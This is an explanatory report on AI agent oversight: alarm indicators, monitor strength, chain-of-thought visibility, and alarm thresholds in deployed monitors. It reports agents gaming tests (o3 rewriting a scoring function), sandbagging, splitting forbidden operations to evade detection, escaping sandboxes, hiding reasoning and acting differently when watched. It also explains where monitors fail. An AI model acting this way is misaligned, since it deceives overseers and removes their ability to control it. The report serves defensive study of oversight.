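| Moved before the harm | Yes, but peaked afterwards | Yes, on the one crash day studied | Yes |
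| Warning longer than response | About two hours, if the 90th percentile counts as an alarm | About two minutes, enough only for an automatic response | About two days, against the 5.5 hours OpenAI took to begin stopping the runs |
| Better than simple measures | No, VIX predicted price moves better | Better than the trading rate on one pair of days | Already a simple measure |
| Few alarms in quiet periods | No, higher on 49 earlier days | Untested, perhaps four readings a day | Untested, though the normal value should be zero |

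The simplest indicator does best, but it would raise far more alarms in a company whose agents are supposed to work together.

### Why one or two disasters are not enough

An operator who looks back after a single serious failure will almost always find something that changed beforehand. Suppose the operator examines 20 indicators that are unrelated to the failure and independent of one another. Each is above its 95th percentile 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one was that high just before the failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

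Adjusting the settings makes this worse. If the operator tries ten combinations of window and limit for each indicator, there are 200 candidates. If these are independent, at least one is virtually certain to have been high before a single failure, and the chance that at least one was high before both of two failures is 39%. With five failures, the chance that any useless candidate was high before all of them falls below 0.01%. Versions of the same indicator overlap, so there are fewer than 200 separate candidates, but the operator will rarely know how many fewer.

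Easley and colleagues' results show how much settings can matter. With their standard settings, 52% of the periods in which VPIN stayed within one narrow band of its top quarter included a price move above 0.75%. With the best combination they tried, the figure was 79%. The 79% reflects settings chosen with hindsight. To estimate future performance, an operator has to fix the settings on one set of incidents and test them on another.

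### From markets to AI agents

The same statistical errors occur with agent traffic. It also has busy and quiet periods, and mixing them will inflate the branching ratio. Any indicator that groups messages by the minute may change only because agents have become faster, which an operator can check by replaying an ordinary day's log at twice the speed. The operator can also shuffle which agent sent each message. If the indicator barely changes, it isn't measuring who talks to whom.

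Markets have other advantages that agent systems lack. An exchange stamps every trade with the same clock, whereas agents' logs may come from several machines whose clocks disagree by more than the delay between two messages. A market also has a price, so researchers can roughly agree when a crash began and how bad it was, but harm among agents has no common unit. In the OpenAI case, the harm could have begun with the first unauthorised message, the stolen credentials or the first data taken, and this choice changes the warning time by up to two days. Operators should therefore define the harmful event before they calculate how early an indicator moved.

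Market records are also far more complete than records of AI agents. Filimonov and Sornette's first study used more than 2.4 billion records covering over twelve years of trading. Few operators have even one year of comparable data on their agents, and a new model or prompt can change an agent's normal behavior. After each change, the operator has to collect quiet-period data again, and alarms during that time deserve less confidence.

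Staged failures can fill part of the gap. An operator could plant a false claim or a malicious prompt in a test copy of the population and measure how long before the damage each indicator moved. Twenty staged failures would give a much better estimate than a single real failure, but only for the kinds of failure the operator thought to stage.

Financial authorities face the same problem with AI in markets. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) reviews analyses published between 2023 and 2025 by the OECD, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements. Their concerns include dependence on a few outside suppliers, models that behave alike, cyber risk and the speed at which automated decisions spread. The first two correspond to indicators of concentration and similarity. In Gong's model, the risk also depends partly on how much of agents' behaviour supervisors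 can observe. The paper's only data are on how markets reacted to announcements of new AI capabilities, and Gong acknowledges that these data do not validate the wider model.

Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System who write in a personal capacity, say the numbers in their models are illustrative. They call fitting such models to data from real deployments and markets the central open problem. Limiting dependence on any single foundation model, as they advise, does not require predicting when a fault will occur, so it does not have to wait for that work. The four conditions apply once an authority wants to use an indicator as an alarm. Testing them would require firms to report when incidents began and what their agents did in ordinary weeks.

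## Choosing the monitor: how much weaker it can be

A weaker monitor is cheaper, faster and easier to trust, but it may not be capable enough to recognise misbehaviour. An operator can measure this by planting misbehaviour and counting how much the monitor misses. Its trustworthiness is harder to measure, because a model that would collude with the agents in real use might still report them in a test. In practice, operators usually choose the least capable model that misses few enough harmful actions.

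How weak the monitor can be depends on what it must recognise and how much of the agent's work it can see. A monitor that was good enough last year can fail because agents have become more capable or because they now leave less evidence, and these problems need different remedies.

### Why judging can be easier than doing

A monitor needs the least ability to recognise a harmful action when the action breaks a simple rule, such as a ban on sending passwords to outside addresses. The monitor can also compare the agent's actions with its assigned task, which makes unrelated activity easier to notice. For example, an agent doesn't need to scan its computer for security weaknesses to look up election results.

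Long plans are also easier for the monitor to catch, because the agent has to hide every step. If the monitor had an independent 10% chance of noticing each step, it would catch a one-step theft 10% of the time and a 20-step theft 88% of the time.

This advantage disappears when recognising a harm takes the same knowledge as causing it. To find a deliberate flaw in a trading program, for example, a monitor has to work out what the correct program would do, which can be as hard as writing it. The advantage also shrinks when one plausible action can do the damage, or when the monitor depends on the agent to explain what it is doing.

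*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly that dependence can mislead a weak judge. Language models acted as judges, choosing between two answers to each question in nine tasks that covered reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. In one set-up, a stronger model picked an answer and argued for it while the judge asked questions. The judge found the stronger model equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued for the other answer, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers, though a bit worse at accepting right ones.

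In the reading tasks, judges that heard a debate outperformed judges that answered without seeing the article, but not judges that could read it. In the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. These results suggest that a monitor should see the agent's full record, not just the agent's account of it.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a "Guard", which is the monitor, and a "Houdini", the agent trying to get past it. Every model gets a separate skill rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess uses. The chance that the monitor wins is

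1 / (1 + 10^((agent's rating − monitor's rating)/400)).

A monitor with the same Elo rating as the agent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off when further ability no longer helps. Models followed roughly this pattern in a simple counting game, where they stopped improving once they had found the winning strategy.

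The slope of the rising part determines how quickly a monitor falls behind as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose a monitor and an agent of equal general ability are evenly matched. If every 100 points of general ability add 50 points to the agent's skill at hiding, an agent 400 points more capable gains 200 points of hiding skill, and the monitor's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If extra general ability adds nothing to that skill, the monitor's chance stays at 50% however capable the agent becomes.

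The levelling off means that paying for a more capable monitor is a waste if a cheap model already recognises a certain kind of misbehaviour as well as any model can. This may be true for checking payments against a list of approved accounts, but it almost certainly isn't for reviewing the design of a new encryption system.

#### Chains of overseers

When a trusted model is too weak to oversee a much stronger one directly, a chain of models might work. The trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one and, if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success to get the chance that the whole chain works.

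In one example, the agent is 500 points more capable than the trusted monitor, but the game gives the monitor a 200-point advantage over an agent of equal ability. Each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. If the monitor watches the agent directly, it is 300 points behind and has a 15% chance of success. With one intermediate model, each overseer is 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time. Both must win, so the chain succeeds about 18% of the time. A second intermediate model lowers the chance to 16% because it adds a third step that can fail.

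Chains help much more when the game strongly favours the monitor. With a 600-point advantage and a 1,000-point gap, direct oversight succeeds only 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into five 200-point steps would raise this to 62%, with each step succeeding 91% of the time. If the game gives the monitor no advantage at equal ability, adding steps lowers the chance of success.

The multiplication assumes that failures are independent. A blind spot shared by all the models would break that assumption, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could either increase or reduce errors. A chain also takes time to build, because someone has to check each intermediate model before trusting it. A chain can therefore be used to prepare a better monitor in advance, but it offers little help during an incident.

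#### Results of the four games

The researchers measured the slopes in four games and used them to estimate how often the best chain would succeed against an agent 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | The monitor's job | Whom general ability helps | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one hidden enemy | Both sides, but the monitor more | 13.5% |
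| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | The judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate hidden flaw in a program | Both sides, but the attacker much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | The monitor, hardly the escaping AI | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but guessing would give 50%. All four estimates get worse as the gap widens.

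These numbers are poor predictions for a real monitor. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The estimates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, which assumes that neither side's skill levels off.

The backdoor result is also less alarming than it looks, because the attacker's steep slope in this game reflects programming skill rather than skill at deception. More capable attackers won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked. The monitor was no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a more capable model had written it.

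The games also leave out much of what a monitor has to deal with. The rules for Backdoor Code penalise a missed backdoor but not a false alarm, so a monitor that flagged every program would never lose. The attackers were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and their backdoors were often obvious to people. Planning an escape in a role-play is very different from carrying one out. The monitors saw only what their opponents said or did, whereas real monitors can often read the agent's reasoning.

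### What monitors catch in experiments

#### More computation and more to read

OpenAI tested whether extra computation could make up for a less capable monitor. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025), which summarises the study by Guan and colleagues, describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations changed the agent's surroundings, such as by adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell that the agent had used the change. Others tested whether a monitor could identify the method behind a solution or predict misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding task.

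In one comparison, many monitors watched the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking, and the amount of computation each monitor used was varied. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, but reasoning models also improved when they had more time to think. In a second comparison, with o4-mini as the agent, extra computation improved monitoring more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought than when it could read only actions and answers.

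An organisation with a weak monitor should therefore try giving it the agent's reasoning text and more time before replacing it. This won't work for everything. Monitors did very poorly on a test of whether an agent was telling users what they wanted to hear, even though OpenAI's models were easy to monitor on most other tests.

#### Varying both the monitor and the agent

In January 2026, METR published early results from tests that varied the capability of both the monitor and the agent. Each agent had an ordinary assignment, such as finding a number on Wikipedia or completing a machine-learning exercise, and a secret side task. The nine side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing software with a known security flaw. METR described only the ordinary assignment to the monitor, which estimated from each transcript the probability that the agent was doing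 something else. METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of runs in which the agent did only its ordinary assignment would trigger an alarm.

More capable monitors caught more side tasks, though more capable agents also finished more of them unnoticed. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long aStask takes a person if the model can complete it about half the time. When monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped to predict how often the agent finished its side task unnoticed. If an operator keeps the same monitor while the agent's time horizon grows from four hours to eight, that ratio doubles, so the operator should expect more misses. Part of the trend may be due to agents getting better at finishing the side tasks.

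Access to reasoning made a large difference for one agent and a small one for another:

| Agent | Average catch rate without reasoning | Average catch rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

Monitors had access to GPT-5's full reasoning but only to summaries of Claude's, which may explain the smaller gain for Claude. METR corrected the GPT-5 figures in July 2026, after first reporting an improvement of more than 50 percentage points. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI models monitored GPT-5 when its reasoning was visible, which matters if models judge related models more leniently.

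The transcripts show that a monitor can be too weak in several ways. GPT-4 Turbo overlooked an agent that downloaded and ran a tool for finding security holes, and assigned zero probability to the agent doing anything beyond its assignment. GPT-4o noticed the same tool in another run but excused it as part of the assignment. Other monitors couldn't process whole transcripts. About 23% were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and METR recorded a score of zero for each of them. Splitting long transcripts into pieces could fix this, but the monitor might then miss connections between the pieces.

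Strong monitors failed too, mostly when a side task needed just one subtle action. But GPT-5 also missed some behaviour that METR thinks a person would have found odd. One agent's side task was to write a nonsense phrase about ladybirds and dragons into a file. It put the phrase among its notes, searched the file to check it was there, and then added it again. GPT-5 gave this a probability of 3%, below the alarm threshold of 12%.

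METR's results show a trend but don't establish how much weaker a monitor can safely be. METR had at most about 120 innocent runs for setting a threshold, so about six runs determined where it lay, and in the worst cases the uncertainty spanned about 50 percentage points. Few agents used sophisticated ways to hide, so a more determined agent might escape detection more often. Better instructions, however, might improve the monitors.

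#### Good for counting cases, poor for catching every one

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated an earlier METR experiment with newer models. Human reviewers had labelled transcripts of frontier models working on METR's software and research tasks. Hall and Thompson asked five models, from the small GPT-5 nano to GPT-6 Astra, to find the misbehaviour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides how capable it is.

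The reward hacking was sometimes blatant. In one case, o3 was asked to build a program for solving contest problems. It found that it shared a software library with the grading program, and changed the scoring function to pass everything. It explained this in its reasoning, and all the monitors caught it. The sandbagging cases were more artificial. METR typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its work and then removing those instructions from the reasoning, so these cases may differ from what an agent would do on its own.

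Hall and Thompson conclude that these monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where nearly every case must be caught. By their figures for sandbagging, if a monitor has a 20% chance of missing each case, independently of the others, there is a 49% chance that it misses at least one of three.

Estimating how common a behaviour is doesn't require catching every case. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones, and the share of harmful transcripts is q, the share it flags is

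0.80q + 0.05(1 − q).

If the monitor flags 8% of all transcripts, q is 4%. The operator then knows roughly how common harmful transcripts are, but not which ones are harmful. The estimate is reliable only if the monitor's error rates on the operator's transcripts match those in the test.

A more capable model may also refuse to act as a monitor. Hall and Thompson tried to include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to review the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have solved this, but the researchers kept the wording close to METR's so the results would be comparable.

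### What monitors can see is shrinking

These experiments suggest that a weaker monitor needs plenty to read, but agents are leaving less for it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. It found that the chain of thought was the most informative source for monitors but was under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight and works best when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Methods that examine a model's internal activations are not yet mature enough to take over. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or reversing them, would be enough to prevent harm. Even so, UK AISI judged at the time that existing techniques largely worked.

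By December, Taylor and colleagues had measured several of these changes. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads reasoning text can't check reasoning that the agent never writes down.

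Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described such poor control as reassuring. Models in the UK tests were explicitly told what to omit, so the results show their ability to do it, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

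Another test measured how often agents escaped a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what they can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

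The other 55% of attempts include failed escapes as well as detected ones, so the 45% figure is not a miss rate. The increase could therefore mean that agents got better at escaping, at looking innocent, or both. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which fits the idea that long plans are harder to hide.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect that someone is watching. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. The developers' own results are consistent with the UK institute's. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors. The GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of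 thought contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

The trend may be hard to reverse, because some of the changes that make models more capable also make them harder to monitor. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models can do more without written reasoning when their base models predict text better, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers caution that neither ability perfectly measures monitorability, but they expect the chain of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models advance. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also found that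 better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning, and wants every frontier developer to publish measurements of both.

### Telling lost visibility from a capability gap

A monitor can miss an action because it fails to interpret the evidence correctly (a capability gap) or because the evidence is missing from its input (a loss of visibility). A better monitor can narrow the capability gap, but even an excellent one may be unable to make up for missing evidence. Both problems can produce the same miss rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which one to fix.

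An operator can tell whether a weak monitor misses misbehaviour because it isn't capable enough or because the evidence is missing by running it and a much stronger monitor on the same records of planted misbehaviour, with both set to the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the weak monitor catches 50% and the strong one 80%. A capability gap then explains at least 30 of the 50 percentage points that the weak monitor misses. If both catch about 50%, the evidence for the rest is probably missing, or at least too hard to detect for any monitor the operator could buy. The operator can trust the strong model less here than in live use, because they already know which records are harmful.

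Repeating the test without the chain of thought shows how much the monitor depends on it. In METR's tests, hiding GPT-5's reasoning lowered the average catch rate by 28 percentage points, mostly because the monitor could see less. A monitor with such a large drop could suddenly become inadequate when a new agent writes out less of its reasoning, even if that agent is no more capable. A monitor that does about as well without the reasoning is less vulnerable to this change, provided its catch rate is already high enough.

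To narrow a capability gap, the operator can give the monitor more time, ask it a narrower question or choose a more capable model. If the monitor has lost visibility into the agent, the operator has to change the agent. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that a smaller agent that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly lower performance a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once and tested capability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the tax could differ for other work.

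Asking the agent questions afterwards can also recover some evidence. OpenAI had agents answer follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything sketchy, while they still had access to their earlier reasoning. This improved monitoring, especially when the agents had originally reasoned little. Most of the useful information was in the agents' new reasoning, so a monitor that saw only their answers gained less. These results were preliminary. Because the questioning takes time, it is better suited to reviewing an alarm than to approving every action.

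If neither approach recovers enough evidence, the operator should restrict what the agent can do. A stronger monitor would cost more without solving the problem.

The fairest way to compare monitors is to test them on the agent the organisation will run, instructed to hide its misbehaviour as well as it can. Each candidate should see the same records it will see in use and be set to the same false-alarm rate. The operator can then choose the cheapest candidate that meets the target and test it again whenever the agent changes. But small tests can't support strong claims. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 planted cases, its true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would require it to catch about 300 cases in a row, and even that result would only cover the kinds of misbehaviour in the test.

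### Judging interactions between agents

In the OpenAI, METR, Hall and Thompson, and UK sandbox experiments, monitors judged one agent at a time, so the results don't show how much weaker a monitor can be when the harm comes from interactions between agents. Of the four games, Mafia comes closest to testing this, because players have to find a deceiver in a group conversation. But there is only one deceiver in a group of six, and the players know that there is one. A monitor of a real population wouldn't know how many agents were involved, if any.

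Kenton and colleagues' debates also involve two agents, but the rules make them oppose each other, which is what helps the judge. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Agents that work together in a company have even less reason than debaters do to expose one another's mistakes.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is some of the best evidence on how AI systems judge a real group. METR had to use AI agents for much of the analysis because the transcripts were too long for people to read. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that these agents were often unreliable and might have made errors that nobody caught. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That would be a serious weakness in a monitor of groups, since a member can sincerely describe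 a harmful joint project as ordinary teamwork. However, METR was analyzing a past incident and didn't measure how often a monitor would have raised an alarm at the time.

Monitoring interactions between agents may require a more capable monitor, or at least one that can read more. One agent's transcript was already too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a group's records can be hundreds of times longer. Communication could also become harder to read. Taylor and colleagues note that today's AI systems store memories and communicate in text, but that future systems might store memories in formats people can't easily interpret.

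Counting connections between agents that have no shared task takes hardly any capability, so simple programs could find unusual groups and a more capable model could read their messages. An operator could test this arrangement in a test copy of the system by dividing a harmful task among several agents so that no single transcript looks suspicious. Comparing a monitor that sees one transcript with one that sees the whole exchange would show how much the wider view helps, and repeating the comparison with models of different capability would show how weak the model reading the messages can be.

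## Setting the monitor's speed, cost and alarm threshold

After choosing a monitor, an operator must decide whether the agent has to wait for the monitor's approval before acting, how suspicious an action must look before the monitor raises an alarm, and how much computing and staff time to spend. These choices affect one another. A monitor that has to answer within a second can't reason for long, so it makes more mistakes, and staff have to spend time on the extra false alarms.

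### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

Blocking monitoring, which checks each action before it runs, can prevent harm but slows the agent down. If an agent makes 500 tool calls in a session and each check takes a second, the session lasts about eight minutes longer. After-the-fact monitoring adds no delay and leaves time for a slower, more capable model, but it prevents harm only if someone can still stop or undo the action when the alarm arrives.

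The time budget is the interval between an action and the moment its harm becomes irreversible. After-the-fact monitoring is fast enough if

wait for review + review + human decision + time to undo < time budget.

Suppose a bank can cancel a supplier payment up to an hour after it is made. If the review starts within 30 minutes and takes 2 minutes, the overseer needs 15 minutes to decide, and cancelling takes 5 minutes, the total is 52 minutes, just within the limit. An email to a customer can't be recalled once it is sent, so a monitor has to approve it first. Alternatively, the operator could hold outgoing emails for an hour, which would allow time to review them after the agent sends them.

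The time budget starts when the agent acts, which can be long before the session ends. If a monitor reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, an action from the first hour of a two-day session may go unread for almost two days. Reviewing long sessions in instalments avoids this.

Without continuous monitoring, an incident can go undetected for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of old transcripts for models that had reached the open internet. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found one January incident only in August.

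A blocking monitor also needs a rule for what happens when it doesn't respond in time. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software library for running small classifiers on a live model's internal activations, lets the operator choose between failing open, which allows the action, and failing closed, which stops it. Failing closed is safer for irreversible actions, but a monitor outage then halts the agents' work. The library can run the same classifier inline, where it can stop the model before its next word, or alongside the model, where it adds no delay.

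### Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode, the blocking monitor in Claude Code, leaves many actions unchecked. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its classifier doesn't check file reads and searches, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. It checks the remaining actions, including system commands, web requests and the launch of sub-agents. In the version Anthropic described, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

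The first stage is instructed to block when in doubt, and gives a one-word verdict. Actions it clears go ahead. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material but reasons in writing before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second stage can reuse most of the first's computation.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions at Anthropic | 8.5% | 0.4% |
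| Misses on 52 real actions that overreached | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it removes false alarms but adds misses. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could easily be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

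Auto mode limits interruptions from false alarms by sending them to the agent instead of a person. The agent receives the classifier's reason for blocking the action and usually finds another approach. Auto mode alerts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every false alarm went to the user, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would often interrupt long sessions. A session with 500 checked actions would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent.

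Later miss rates vary with the test. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with human testers. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, Anthropic cut its miss rate on these attacks from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The synthetic attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for real overreach.

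An independent test found far more misses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but what the agent could act on, or how far it could go, was not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in this test auto mode allowed 115 of 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 it should have allowed (20%). Because the tasks were chosen to be hard, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. But many of the misses were file edits that bypassed the classifier, so an operator should measure errors for the whole system, including actions the monitor doesn't check.

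### OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they finish. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most capable model, and read the whole session, including the agent's chain of thought. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it categorised any suspicious behaviour, rated its severity and alerted staff.

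Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alarms, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest severity. That is about seven alarms a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. Serious misbehaviour may have been rare, or the monitor may have missed it. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported themselves, but employees may notice only obvious cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, which could still amount to tens of thousands of sessions.

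The two companies' different choices suit each monitor's purpose. Auto mode replaced approval prompts for customers who are waiting for their work and whose files an agent could delete in seconds, so it has to be fast and must rarely block legitimate actions. OpenAI wanted to find out how its own agents misbehave, which often requires seeing the whole session. In one case, an agent that had been denied access divided a forbidden operation into steps so that none of them looked suspicious. A monitor checking each step separately might have approved them all. OpenAI responded by rewriting the agent's instructions, so a half-hour delay was acceptable.

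A half-hour delay is still too long to stop a fast attack, and OpenAI hoped eventually to check actions before they run. Its coding agent, Codex, already has an auto-review mode in which a second model does this for actions that need special permissions, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Anthropic also uses both kinds, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company reviews most internal use of its frontier agents after the fact. In summer 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations, it added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

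### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor has auto mode's error rates of 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses. It catches 83 of the harmful actions. It also flags 0.4% of the other 999,900, which is about 4,000. The share of alarms that are real is

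83 / (83 + 4,000) ≈ 2%.

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing the 4,083 alarms takes about 340 hours a day, or the full eight-hour shifts of 43 people.

Catching more harmful actions would barely change these numbers. Catching all of them would raise the share of real alarms only from 2.0% to 2.4%. Halving the false-alarm rate would roughly double that share and halve the work of reviewing alarms. The base rate of harmful actions matters just as much, but operators rarely know it. With 1,000 harmful actions a day instead of 100, about 17% of alarms would be real.

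The table compares several ways to reduce the work. The first two rows use Anthropic's measured error rates, and the others are based on assumptions explained below.

| Design | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Review per day | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 93 | 85,000 | 0.1% | 7,090 hours | 7 |
| Both stages | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 340 hours | 17 |
| Both stages, higher threshold | 70 | 2,000 | 3% | 170 hours | 30 |
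| Both stages, alarms grouped | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 85 hours | 17 or more |
| A third stage added | 75 | 400 | 16% | 40 hours | 25 |

The second stage does the most good. It saves about 6,750 hours of review a day and lets through ten more harmful actions.

For the higher threshold, the table assumes that halving the false alarms raises the miss rate to 30%. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a real monitor, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Using the higher of two thresholds cut the share of harmless coding sessions it flagged from 0.56% to 0.09%. On a separate set of harmful hacking requests, the miss rate rose from 21% to 32%.

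Grouping means a reviewer handles related alarms together, such as all those from one faulty script. With eight alarms per group and ten minutes per group, the work falls to 85 hours. Grouping causes no misses if the reviewer examines every alarm. But a reviewer who looks at three false alarms and dismisses the other five may overlook a real one. If this happened to one real alarm in ten, misses would rise from 17 to 25.

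The third stage in the table is a stronger model that dismisses 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones. It reads only about 4,000 actions a day, so the operator can afford an expensive model. However, its error rates will probably be higher on these actions than on ordinary traffic, because two earlier checks have already failed to clear them.

Each stage can also wrongly filter out a real case. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic has published how often its after-the-fact monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filtering. Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Such mistakes become more likely when 98% of alarms are false.

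### Choosing the threshold

Reviewing every alarm can be worthwhile even if only 2% of them are real. If each review costs $5, the 4,083 daily alarms cost about $20,400 to review, or $246 for each harmful action caught. That is worth paying if those actions would do more than $246 of damage on average.

To set the threshold, the operator needs to know how much each additional catch would cost. Using the first stage alone would catch about ten more harmful actions but add 81,000 false alarms. At $5 per false alarm, each extra catch would cost about $39,000. That could be reasonable for commands that might delete a customer database, but not for most others. It is therefore better to set a separate threshold for each type of action, and to accept many more false alarms where the damage would be severe.

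Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average of three error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless requests that resemble attacks.

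These weights apply to error rates, and the false-alarm rate counts ten times as much as the miss rate. In the example of a million actions, one miss changes the miss rate by a full percentage point, while it takes 10,000 false alarms to change the false-alarm rate by the same amount. Even with the tenfold weight, a single miss therefore counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. An operator should convert such weights into individual errors before copying them, to see whether the trade-off is acceptable.

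The operator also has to decide whether to limit the false-alarm rate per action or per session. Alfano and colleagues set their limit per session because one false alarm can interrupt hours of legitimate work. With a per-action limit, the chance of an interruption would grow with the length of the session.

### Spending a limited inspection budget

An expensive monitor or a person can inspect only some of what agents do. When agents build on each other's work, it makes sense to inspect the outputs that many others depend on. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing these outputs.

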